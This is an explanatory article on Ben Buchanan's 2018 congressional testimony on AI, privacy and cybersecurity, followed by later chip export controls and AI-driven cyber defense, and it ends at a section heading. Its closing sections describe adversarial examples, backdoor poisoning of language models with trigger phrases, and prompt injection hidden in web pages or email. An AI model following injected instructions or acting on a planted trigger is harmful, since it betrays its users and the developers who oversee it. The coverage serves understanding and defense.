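# Ben Buchanan's April 2018 House testimony on AI, cybersecurity and national security

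## The hearing, the witness and the three points of the testimony

On 18 April 2018 Ben Buchanan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard University's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, testified before the US House Oversight and Government Reform Subcommittee on Information Technology. The hearing was the last of three that the subcommittee held on artificial intelligence (AI) that year. Buchanan, one of four witnesses, spoke about privacy, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on the economy.

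People still read this short statement, which Buchanan gave as a postdoctoral fellow, because he went on to help make American policy on AI and computer chips. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan* profile, he worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025, for part of that time as special advisor for AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he recalled that he and a few colleagues spent 2021 and 2022 getting export controls into place. Export controls are government limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad, in this case advanced chips to China. The testimony shows what he thought, and what he told Congress, before he worked on those policies. He later changed his mind on at least one large question, the relative importance of data and computing power.

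### The three hearings

Will Hurd, a Texas Republican with a degree in computer science, chaired the subcommittee. Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Hurd opened the series by saying the goal was a clear idea of what the United States would need to do to remain the world leader in AI, according to the transcript published as the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018).

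Witnesses from industry and academia testified at Part I on 14 February: Amir Khosrowshahi of the chipmaker Intel, Charles Isbell of the Georgia Institute of Technology, Oren Etzioni of the nonprofit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Ian Buck of NVIDIA, which makes graphics processors. Between them they asked for open access to government data, more money for research and better computing education, and warned against heavy regulation. Etzioni wanted Congress to regulate particular applications, such as self-driving cars and talking toys, rather than AI as a field.

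Four federal agency officials testified at Part II, on 7 March: John Everett of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; Keith Nakasone of the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying; James Kurose of the National Science Foundation; and Douglas Maughan of the Department of Homeland Security. The House Oversight Committee's transcript shows that they mostly described work already under way, such as a Homeland Security system that blocked more than 120,000 nuisance calls a month. Route Fifty's *AI takes root across agencies* (2018) reported that the members concentrated on the president's budget, which by Kelly's figures would cut research and development outside the Defense Department by 21.2 percent.

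By April the subcommittee had a list of problems, including bias, privacy and global competitiveness. The House Oversight Committee's central question for Part III was what role the government should have in dealing with them.

### The panel of 18 April

The session ran from 2:02 to 3:37 p.m. in the Rayburn House Office Building. Each of the four witnesses had five minutes to speak before questions, and each made a different request.

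- Gary Shapiro, president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body of 2,200 companies, asked for light regulation and for national goals, such as halving road deaths by a set date.
- Jack Clark, strategy and communications director of OpenAI, asked the government to measure AI progress, partly by running competitions, and to lead in setting international norms for the use of the technology.
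- Terah Lyons, executive director of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies had founded together with civil-society and academic groups, asked lawmakers to help work out best practices alongside industry and researchers.
- Buchanan asked Congress to take up subjects that are important before they become urgent, and to find out how American companies store and secure the data they hold on Americans.

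Recent news about personal data shaped the hearing. Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had answered questions in Congress the week before. Kelly also brought up Equifax, the credit bureau, which had announced in September 2017 that hackers had reached the personal data of more than 140 million Americans. The week of the hearing, as FedScoop's *Experts advise lawmakers on how to overcome AI’s ethical challenges* noted, it emerged that another firm, LocalBlox, had left 48 million records on an open server.

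Buchanan gave his three points roughly equal weight, but the members spent far more time on privacy than he had. In the House Oversight Committee's transcript of Part III, Kelly introduced him as the witness who could explain what new protections for consumers might look like, then spent almost the whole first round of questions asking him about them.

### The witness and his primer

Buchanan, who was not a computer scientist, had a doctorate in war studies from King's College London. Oxford University Press had published his first book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, in 2017. In his prepared statement for the *Game Changers* hearing, he described his specialty as how nations deploy technology, with a focus on cybersecurity and AI. His work on AI was fairly new. He told ChinaTalk that he began exploring the field in 2014 and 2015, while working mainly on cyber operations, because it raised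 broader questions than the contest between hackers and defenders did.

Buchanan's main credential on AI in April 2018 was *Machine Learning for Policymakers* (Buchanan and Miller 2017), a paper from the previous June that he cited in the first footnote of his statement. He wrote it with Taylor Miller, a medical student in New York who had worked on health policy in Washington, to teach machine learning to people with no technical training. They argued that generalists can understand how these systems work, and that it is dangerous for them to believe otherwise. They also expected that machine learning would soon affect the areas most congressional committees oversee.

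Machine learning is a way of building software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Buchanan and Miller explained the difference with a spam filter. In the older approach, a programmer might write a rule that marks every email with "cheap imported drugs" in its subject line as spam. The rule is simple, but a spammer can evade it just by changing "cheap" to "discounted".

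In the machine learning approach, engineers collect many emails and label each one as spam or not spam. These labeled examples are the training data. The engineers also choose a model, which is in effect a formula with many adjustable settings (the parameters), and a cost function, which measures how far the model's answers are from the correct labels. The program starts with arbitrary settings, checks its error, adjusts the settings to reduce the error, and repeats until it can improve no further. It then applies the finished settings to new emails. Buchanan and Miller borrowed a common image of this process, in which the program turns thousands of knobs on a box until the mistakes are as few as possible.

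Learning from labeled examples is called supervised learning. The paper also covers two other kinds. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for structure in unlabeled data, for instance by sorting a company's customers into groups with similar tastes. In reinforcement learning, the program acts in an environment and adjusts to the rewards and failures that follow. AlphaGo, the system from the AI company DeepMind that beat the world's top players at the board game Go, improved this way by playing millions of games against itself.

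The subcommittee had already heard a similar explanation at Part II, where Everett divided the history of AI into two waves. The first started in the 1950s with handcrafted rules, and the second in the 1990s with machine learning. As in the spam example, Everett said the first wave stalled because every rule has exceptions, and writing down enough knowledge to cover them proved impractical in many cases.

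### The AI triad

Buchanan began the substance of his testimony with what he called a simplification, writing that most modern AI systems rely on a triad of data, computing power and learning algorithms. The data are the examples, and the learning algorithm is the procedure for adjusting the model's settings in response to them. Computing power, which people in the field often shorten to "compute", is the hardware capacity for doing the arithmetic. Much of it is needed because each small adjustment takes a fresh round of calculation.

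An example from Buck at Part I shows how the three depend on one another. Buck said that teaching a computer to recognize vehicles accurately takes about 100 million data points and images. The training would take months on ordinary processors, but took about a day on systems built on graphics processors. Even with the same data and method, a team that waits months for each result can try far fewer ideas than one that waits a day.

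The subcommittee had already heard about the three parts of the triad in February. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who had worked in the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s, asked what had changed since then, and Khosrowshahi named computing power, data and innovation in algorithms. Buchanan ranked the three, writing that the role of data is the most vital to understand for many policy purposes, and his first point follows from that choice.

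### The three points, and how much of them is national security

The first point is that machine learning systems improve with more data, that much of the useful data is private, and that the companies and agencies collecting it too often fail to protect it. The second is that automation will change both attack and defense in cybersecurity, that AI systems have their own security weaknesses, and that too little research goes into keeping them safe. The third is about the economy, where Buchanan expected both gains and losses but worried that the changes would come too fast for governments to anticipate or counteract. He wanted more teaching of computer science, statistics and machine learning.

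Little of the testimony is about national security in the usual sense. Buchanan did not use the phrase in his prepared statement or at the hearing. Three of the statement's twelve paragraphs deal with the security of computers and AI systems, whoever owns them. There is nothing on weapons, armed forces or espionage. The other relevant passages are a sentence on China, which Buchanan wrote had begun to invest dramatically in education and research, and a closing line in which he called AI "exciting, economically vital, and geopolitically important".

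Buchanan's testimony includes nothing from the 2017 paper's section on future war. In that section, he and Miller discussed swarms of semi-autonomous aircraft, jamming equipment that adapts to an enemy's signals in real time, and the role machines might have in decisions to kill. They recommended that governments study such uses, in both classified and open settings, before rushing to deploy them. Buchanan may have left this material out because the hearing was about public policy in general and was held by a subcommittee responsible for information technology.

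Most of the talk of rivalry came from the members and their staff. When it announced the series, the House Oversight Committee described American competitiveness in AI as a national security issue, and Hurd began Part III by warning that both allies and potential adversaries were pursuing dominance in the technology. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked the most direct question on the subject. He raised the weaponization of AI and asked Clark whether the Commerce Department needed authority to control AI exports, as the government had controlled satellite and nuclear technology. Clark replied that export controls do not really apply to AI, and nobody put the question to Buchanan.

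Buchanan also had little chance to speak about his own specialty. After Clark answered a question about AI and cyber attacks, Buchanan added two sentences on signs of growing autonomy in attacks and suggested that the panel could return to the subject later. The only later question close to the subject came from Kelly, who asked about using AI against online crime, from rogue pharmacies to identity theft.

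### Two texts

Buchanan submitted a prepared statement with six footnotes for the record. His oral testimony consists of his opening remarks and his answers to members. The online text of the official transcript has only a placeholder where the prepared statements belong, so anyone who wants the whole testimony has to read both documents.

The written and oral versions of the testimony overlap heavily, but Buchanan told the members he would try not to repeat the other witnesses. He therefore left out the passage on education, the line about geopolitical importance and the sentence on China, so the oral version does not mention competition with China.

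In other places his spoken testimony went further than the written version. He wrote that the learning mechanisms of AI systems "can be misled", and at the hearing he named a method, feeding them poisoned datasets. Both versions play down the *Terminator* films as a guide to AI safety, the research meant to keep AI systems doing what their designers intend, but only the spoken one adds that the risk is "still quite severe". He was more cautious in speech about differential privacy, a technique that adds measured random noise to data so that totals stay useful while each person's record stays hidden. He wrote that large datasets treated this way keep "almost all of their value", but told the members that they keep "a great deal" of it.

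In answering questions, Buchanan made points that were not in his prepared statement. His bluntest comment on privacy, that an organization unable to protect data should not collect it, was a reply to Kelly. The prepared statement does not contain the word "bias", and everything he told the subcommittee about biased algorithms, including a warning about proprietary software in criminal sentencing, was in response to Hurd.

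## Data, privacy and the later turn to computing power

Buchanan's privacy argument starts from the claim that machine learning systems improve with more data. In his prepared statement for the House Oversight Committee, he called data their fuel and wrote that many economic, scientific and technological breakthroughs had probably not happened yet because nobody had assembled the right data sets. Companies and government agencies therefore have a reason to collect as much as they can, and he expected that incentive to grow.

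He cited as evidence a 2001 study by Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research. They tested several learning algorithms on choosing the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label examples by hand. Earlier work had used about a million words of text or less, and Banko and Brill used up to a billion. Accuracy kept rising as the data grew, and weak algorithms trained on a lot of data outperformed good ones trained on little. The study supports Buchanan's claim for one narrow task, using text that was not private. It was a guess that personal data would bring similar gains on other tasks, and he stressed that such data only "might" be useful.

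Buchanan named three risks in collecting data. Hackers may steal it, as they did at Equifax. People with access may misuse it. An organization may also gather data for one purpose and later use it for another, which he called secondary use. He added that anonymization often works less well than promised. In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, date of birth and sex are together enough to single out 87 percent of Americans.

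Buchanan's rule that organizations should not collect data they cannot protect is simple but hard to apply. He offered no test of who can protect data, and an organization may not learn that its defenses are inadequate until hackers get in. He did describe two techniques that let organizations learn from data while exposing less of it.

### Differential privacy and the coin-flip survey

When Kelly asked for a lay explanation of differential privacy, Buchanan described a survey that asks every member of Congress, "Have you committed a crime?" Each member flips a coin in private. On heads, the member answers truthfully. On tails, the member flips again and lets the second coin decide the answer. (Kelly and Hurd both volunteered that they had not committed a crime.)

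Suppose that a share p of the members are guilty. Half of all members answer truthfully, which adds p/2 to the share of "yes" answers. The other half answer at random, and half of them say "yes", which adds 1/4. Anyone who knows the procedure can then work backward from the answers:

expected share of "yes" = p/2 + 1/4

p = 2 × (share of "yes" − 1/4)

If the true rate among the 435 members of the House were 10 percent, about 30 percent of them, or 131 members, would say "yes". Subtracting 25 points from the 30 percent and doubling the result gives the true rate.

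A single "yes" is weak evidence of guilt. About 98 of those 131 members are innocent and said "yes" only because of how their coins landed, while about 33 are guilty. A "yes" therefore raises the chance that a particular member is guilty from 10 percent to 25 percent, and the member can always attribute the answer to the coin.

Differential privacy measures this protection with a parameter, ε. Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. In the survey, a guilty member says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an innocent one with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

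This method reduces accuracy. If each answer is an independent draw with a 30 percent chance of "yes", the standard error of the share is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 435), or 2.2 percentage points. Doubling the share to find p also doubles the error, to about 4.4 points. An estimate of 10 percent would then be compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 19 percent. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people, so reducing it to one point would take about 8,400 respondents. Buchanan's claim that data sets keep most of their value holds for simple questions about large groups, but much less well for small groups.

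In Buchanan's survey, the answers are noisy before they reach the database, so a thief gets only noisy answers. In another common arrangement, an organization keeps the exact records and adds noise only to the statistics it publishes, as the US Census Bureau did for the 2020 census. Those statistics can be much more accurate for the same ε, but hackers can still steal the exact records.

By 2025 large technology companies were using differential privacy for fairly narrow jobs. Apple used it to learn which emoji are popular, and Google used it to improve word suggestions on its phone keyboard. Training a language model this way is harder. Engineers limit how much any one example can change the model's parameters, then add random noise to each adjustment, which hides individual examples but also makes learning less efficient. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September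 2025, performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier.

### On-device processing

Buchanan's other technique was to run the AI system where the user's data already is, such as on a phone. The user's words or pictures then don't have to go to a central server, where a company could pool them with other people's or a hacker could steal them. This protects what people put into a finished system, but not the personal data that developers have already gathered to train it.

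Phones do more AI processing on the device now than in 2018. Apple's 2025 software, for example, ran a language model of about three billion parameters on the phone and sent harder requests to Apple's servers. The most capable models are far too large for a phone, so using them still means sending data to someone else's computers.

Kelly asked why more companies did not use such safeguards. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Buchanan answered that the safeguards take enormous technical skill and that some companies want to see and combine the data because their business depends on it. Training more engineers would help only with the shortage of skill, because a company that makes its money from personal data would still have no reason to stop collecting it.

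### Issa's safe harbor

Late in the hearing, Issa suggested using the law to change companies' incentives. Under a safe harbor, a company that followed agreed best practices would face limited liability if something still went wrong. Shapiro liked the idea but thought it would be very difficult to do for privacy and leaks. He compared the safe harbor to the $50 cap that Congress put on cardholders' liability when credit cards were new, which made people more willing to give up cash.

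Issa saw heads nodding and asked whether anyone disagreed. Lyons had no comment on safe harbors specifically. Buchanan said he would support them for practices that actually protected privacy and security, but that the practices then in place fell far short. He worried that everyone would agree on weak standards, call them best practices and "think our work is done".

Issa replied that nobody assumes a Model T is the safest car on the road. He described a man who lost a limb on a lathe built in 1932 and sued the manufacturer about 50 years later, and said it had taken a law to stop courts from applying modern standards to old machines. But Issa limited the comparison to products the maker no longer owns or controls. A company controls the personal data it stores, so the lathe is a poor guide to what the company should owe its customers. A safe harbor for stored data would need standards that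 rise over time, or it would produce the result Buchanan feared.

### From data to computing power

Buchanan told the subcommittee in 2018 that data was the most important part of the triad to understand. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 and reprinted by Al Majalla, he argued that policymakers were paying too much attention to data and treating computing power as a boring commodity. He also called the comparison of data to oil a trope, although he had called data "fuel" himself in 2018.

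Buchanan cited OpenAI's finding that the computing power behind the largest AI projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. GPT-3, OpenAI's then new text generator, was trained on almost a trillion words of human writing, but the training also took about 3 × 10^23 calculations.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he changed his mind between 2018 and 2020, and that the strongest technical signal was the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had measured how a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls as the model, its training data and its computing power grow. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by about 11 percent, and the pattern held over a very wide range. Developers could now estimate how much a bigger investment would reduce the loss before they made it. Data still mattered, because the gains also depended on increasing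 model size and training data.

Buchanan's focus had also changed by 2020. In 2018 he was concerned with what companies and agencies know about Americans, so data was the obvious place to look. His 2020 article was about how the United States could stay ahead of China. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but only a handful of factories make advanced chips. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States controlled more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, and China imported 84 percent of its chips.

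The 2020 view of what drives AI progress now needs some correction. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, or at most about 300 times as many as GPT-3. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better methods. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes six months of computing today would take about one month on the same machines a year from now.

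Some of that progress came from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. They trained small models on the combinations and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the balance may differ in the biggest systems.

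If it does hold there, data mattered more than Buchanan allowed in 2020, but for a different reason than he gave in 2018. The improvements that Patel and Han measured came from collecting public text more widely and filtering it better. They did not require the medical and financial records that Buchanan wanted companies to protect.

### The chip controls of October 2022

Clark had argued to Issa that export controls do not really apply to AI, because the technology runs on consumer hardware, takes the form of software and rests on mathematics that 17-year-olds learn in every country. He saw no specific thing to control, so he wanted countries to develop shared norms. Issa answered that his own high school had not been Caltech, and that he might have a different view on export controls.

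Clark was right that governments can do little to stop the spread of mathematics and software, but his answer was weak on hardware. A month after the hearing, his employer, OpenAI, published the finding of 300,000-fold growth in computing power that Buchanan later used. Training on that scale takes large numbers of specialized chips, which a government can control. Buchanan did not raise this point in 2018 either.

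By 2020 Buchanan was at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where he wrote a primer on the AI triad. He joined the White House the next year in a small group that wanted to act on computing power. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, traces the key work on the controls to Buchanan, Jason Matheny and Tarun Chhabra. Buchanan gives much of the credit to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who listened to the group when few people in government cared about AI.

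The controls took effect in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the government had justified them by citing uses such as nuclear weapons and cryptologic modeling, so the case did not depend on predictions about very powerful AI. On AI itself, he argued that a lead in computing power gives the United States time, but that the country gets no credit for the lead if it wastes that time.

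He had wanted to go further. Looking back, he would have restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, earlier than the government did, and used a different technical limit from the start. The 2022 rule depended partly on how fast data could move between chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. In 2023 the government added a limit on performance density, which measures computing power relative to a chip's size.

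### Enforcement and Chinese progress

Buchanan said the best counterargument, which he never heard at the time, was that the US government could not enforce such rules. Chinese companies would buy through subsidiaries, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles enforcement, was chronically underfunded. He wanted to build up the government's capacity rather than abandon the policy, and said the administration had hired probably more than a thousand people for AI work across many agencies in 2023 and 2024.

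Later events have given the objection more weight. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license for advanced chips wherever they are located. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), a gap in enforcement may have let such subsidiaries buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses for 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed that there was a gap. A Fortune commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), put the value of restricted Nvidia chips held by Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

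Critics can also point to how well Chinese developers have done under the controls. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that by July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. This shows that the controls have not stopped China from building strong models, but not how strong those models would have been with unlimited chips. The controls have still caused problems for China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of export controls since the Cold War, cites reports of equipment shortages and low yields of usable chips at Chinese factories.

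Buchanan had seen part of this problem in 2020, when he warned in Foreign Affairs that cutting off Western competition could help China build its own chip industry. He therefore thought limits on chipmaking equipment, which is harder to copy, might be the most promising approach. By late 2025 he was describing better models as only one part of the competition, because the United States could have them and still fall behind if China put AI to better use in its military and intelligence services. He compared this to the tank, which Britain and France invented and Germany later used to overrun much of Europe.

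After the White House, Buchanan became a professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. He told ChinaTalk that he also advises Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies, which gives him a financial connection to the industry he writes about. In the November/December 2025 issue of Foreign Affairs, he and Tantum Collins called for a new bargain between technology companies and the government, warning that the American way of developing AI was reaching its limits. He is concerned about electricity, among other things, and thinks China is far ahead in it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise described the American lead in data centers as fragile because of limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition.

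### Where the controls stand in late 2026

The controls have outlasted the administration that introduced them, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department extended them to remote access. A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could still rent time on them in a data center abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule, in force since 19 November, requires suppliers to get a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center providing companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, with more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to get a license.

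The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Certain customers headquartered in the US are exempt. At the same time, the department formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system.

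Congress is considering further restrictions, including the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* warns that tighter controls could reduce American companies' share of the world market. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds expect Washington to settle somewhere between strictly enforcing the controls and bargaining over them with Beijing.

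## Cyber offense, cyber defense and the safety of AI systems

In 2018, Buchanan knew cybersecurity better than any other field. He began his second point with the automation of attack and defense, which he thought could redefine key parts of the industry.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Buchanan's main example of automation was a contest that the Pentagon's DARPA held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. More than 100 teams entered and seven reached the final, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page. Each finalist's system had to compete without human help.

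The game was a form of capture the flag, a standard hacking exercise. The organizers wrote new software for it and hid flaws in it. Each system had to find the flaws, repair them on its own machines, and find weaknesses in its opponents' machines before the opponents fixed them. DARPA scored the systems on how well they protected their machines, how well they found flaws, and whether the software still worked properly, because a system could otherwise have protected a program by switching it off.

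The final lasted 96 rounds over a little more than nine hours, according to the DARPA archive. Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. DEF CON, the hacking conference next door, then invited Mayhem to play against people in its own contest. According to DARPA (2016), Mike Walker, who managed the challenge, said any result except last place would be shocking. Mayhem finished last, though at times it was ahead of some human teams.

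In a late-2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Buchanan said the machines in the contest could play against each other but were not nearly as good as the best humans. He also pointed out that the contest came before machine learning had reached this kind of work. That made it an odd choice of evidence in 2018, since the rest of his testimony was about systems that learn from data. The contest showed that computers could find and repair flaws by themselves, but not what training on large amounts of data would add.

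In his opening remarks to the House Oversight Committee, Buchanan added that significant automation was already beginning to appear in real attacks, but he gave no example.

### Who gains from automation

Buchanan wrote that it was uncertain whether automation would give attackers or defenders a decisive advantage in the long run. This is hard to predict because the same kind of program can help a software company find and fix flaws or help a hacker find and exploit them. A hacker may need only one flaw, while the company has to find as many as it can, write a patch for each and get customers to install it. But the company can search its code before anyone else sees it.

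For this claim, Buchanan cited *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018), a short essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Schneier was less neutral than the footnote suggests. He argued that computers are good at speed and scale, while people are good at reasoning and at telling a real attack from a false alarm. In his view, attackers were ahead because defense depended more on people, who are slow and easily bored, so defenders would gain more if AI took over some of the human work. He called AI the most promising technology he had seen for bringing defense level with offense, but warned that many of his details were likely to be wrong.

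Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, asked how worried Congress should be about AI-assisted attacks, and Clark expressed the same uncertainty as Buchanan. Clark said the competitions he wanted the government to run would also give early warning of dangerous capabilities.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The government did hold another competition, and Buchanan helped bring it about. He told ChinaTalk that in 2023, while working in the White House, he strongly advocated repeating the 2016 contest with machine learning systems. DARPA ran the new competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, over two years and announced the results in August 2025.

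This time the systems worked on 54 million lines of real open-source software, into which the organizers had inserted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54 of the flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent). At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37 percent and repaired 25 percent. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

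The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java software and six in C software. CyberScoop reported that they produced repairs for 11 of the Java flaws but none of the C flaws. The systems were better at finding flaws than at fixing them, and the gap was clearest for the real flaws.

The AI Cyber Challenge is better evidence than the 2016 contest of what AI can do for defenders, but it can't settle Buchanan's question because nobody was attacking. A hacker with the same tools would not have needed to make the repairs, which were the harder part of the work.

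### A largely automated espionage campaign

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how hackers had used the company's Claude model against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

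Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The hackers got into only a small number of the targets, and the model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

Buchanan had told Connolly that he had no doubt attacks would become more autonomous, and this campaign supports his prediction. It is weaker evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and it reported no comparison with what a human team would have achieved against the same targets. Its investigators also used Claude extensively to analyze the evidence.

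### Buchanan's view in late 2025

By the time of the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan had moved closer to Schneier. He thought AI would improve at finding flaws and at exploiting them at about the same rate. But a very good flaw finder could be built into the tools programmers use every day, so companies could fix their code before releasing it. If "we play our cards right", he said, defenders could end up with the advantage. He credited Chris Rohlf of Meta with making the strongest case for this.

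Buchanan had some early evidence that such a tool was possible. Google's Big Sleep system had found significant, previously unknown flaws, and Google was starting to use AI to repair flaws too. Defenders had also long used automation, from spam filters to systems that sort through millions of signs of a possible intrusion.

Buchanan expected a substantial transition period first. Existing best practices would prevent many attacks, he said, but too few organizations follow them. The same problem could limit the benefit of AI, because finding a flaw doesn't protect a company that never installs the fix.

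### The rush to patch in 2026

A year later, companies were installing software patches faster, and some were causing trouble. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026. Attackers had used at least 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 percent, so defenders with little time need to know which flaws to fix first.

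AI had helped find serious flaws in Java and in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at another security company, said that emergency repairs now go into important systems within hours, often without full testing. These repairs change basic components that other software depends on, so a bad one can bring down much more than the program it was meant to protect.

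*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed repairs to the PHP flaws for an outage at the National Security Agency, while the agency cited scheduled maintenance. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple also had outages that month, but neither the companies nor the government found evidence that these were connected or that hackers had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its own.

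Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under Biden and now an investor, still thought AI helped defenders more. She said it lets companies find ten times as many flaws. That is encouraging if companies fix the flaws in time. But the number of flaws found cannot show whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because hackers can exploit a disclosed flaw until users install the fix. A better measure would be how many break-ins succeed and how much damage they do.

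Schneier had expected computers to take over the slow human parts of defense. They have sped up the search for flaws, but organizations still need time to test and install fixes. This looks much like the difficult transition Buchanan expected, so his original assessment of "uncertain" stands for now.

### Altered inputs and poisoned data

AI systems also have their own weaknesses. Buchanan referred to the study of these weaknesses as adversarial learning. He wrote in his prepared statement for the House Oversight Committee that misled systems can make "bizarre and unpredictable decisions". The more powerful the system, the worse the mistake could be. One way to mislead a system is to poison its data sets, which Buchanan mentioned at the hearing. Another is to alter the inputs to a trained system.

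*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google, gives a well-known example of altered inputs. An image recognition system classified a photograph as a panda with 58 percent confidence. After the researchers changed the image too slightly for a person to notice, the system classified it as a gibbon with 99 percent confidence.

Goodfellow's team kept the model's settings fixed and adjusted the image to increase the model's error. This reverses training, which adjusts the settings to reduce the error. Each number in the image changed only slightly, but an image contains many thousands of numbers, and the effects added up.

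Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. If a spammer could get enough spam labeled "not spam" into the training data for the spam filter in Buchanan's 2017 primer, the finished filter would let similar messages through. Nobody would need to tamper with the filter afterward, and it might work normally on everything else.

Poisoning has become a larger concern because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

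Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents trained the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

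One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. For the largest model, the poisoned share of the training data was tiny:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016 percent

The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them.

Gibberish is only a nuisance, and the team chose it partly because it is easy to measure. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that harmful behavior planted early could survive later clean training in small AI agents, and did so more often in the larger of these agents.

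These results connect Buchanan's first two points in a way he did not. In 2018 he treated the demand for more data mainly as a threat to privacy. It is also a security problem, because a developer who gathers text from many sources cannot check all of it, and adding more clean text may not dilute the bad text.

Language models introduced another problem that Buchanan did not mention in 2018, called prompt injection. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, with no firm barrier between them. Someone can therefore hide an instruction in a web page or an email, and an AI assistant that reads it may follow the instruction. This can happen even when the model's training was sound and the text looks ordinary to other software. The risk is greater when the assistant can send messages or change files.

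The US standards agency NIST (2025) includes this problem in its classification of attacks on AI. According to the OECD's summary, the classification covers altered inputs and poisoning for predictive systems, and adds prompt injection and the security of AI agents for generative systems.

### AI safety in 2018

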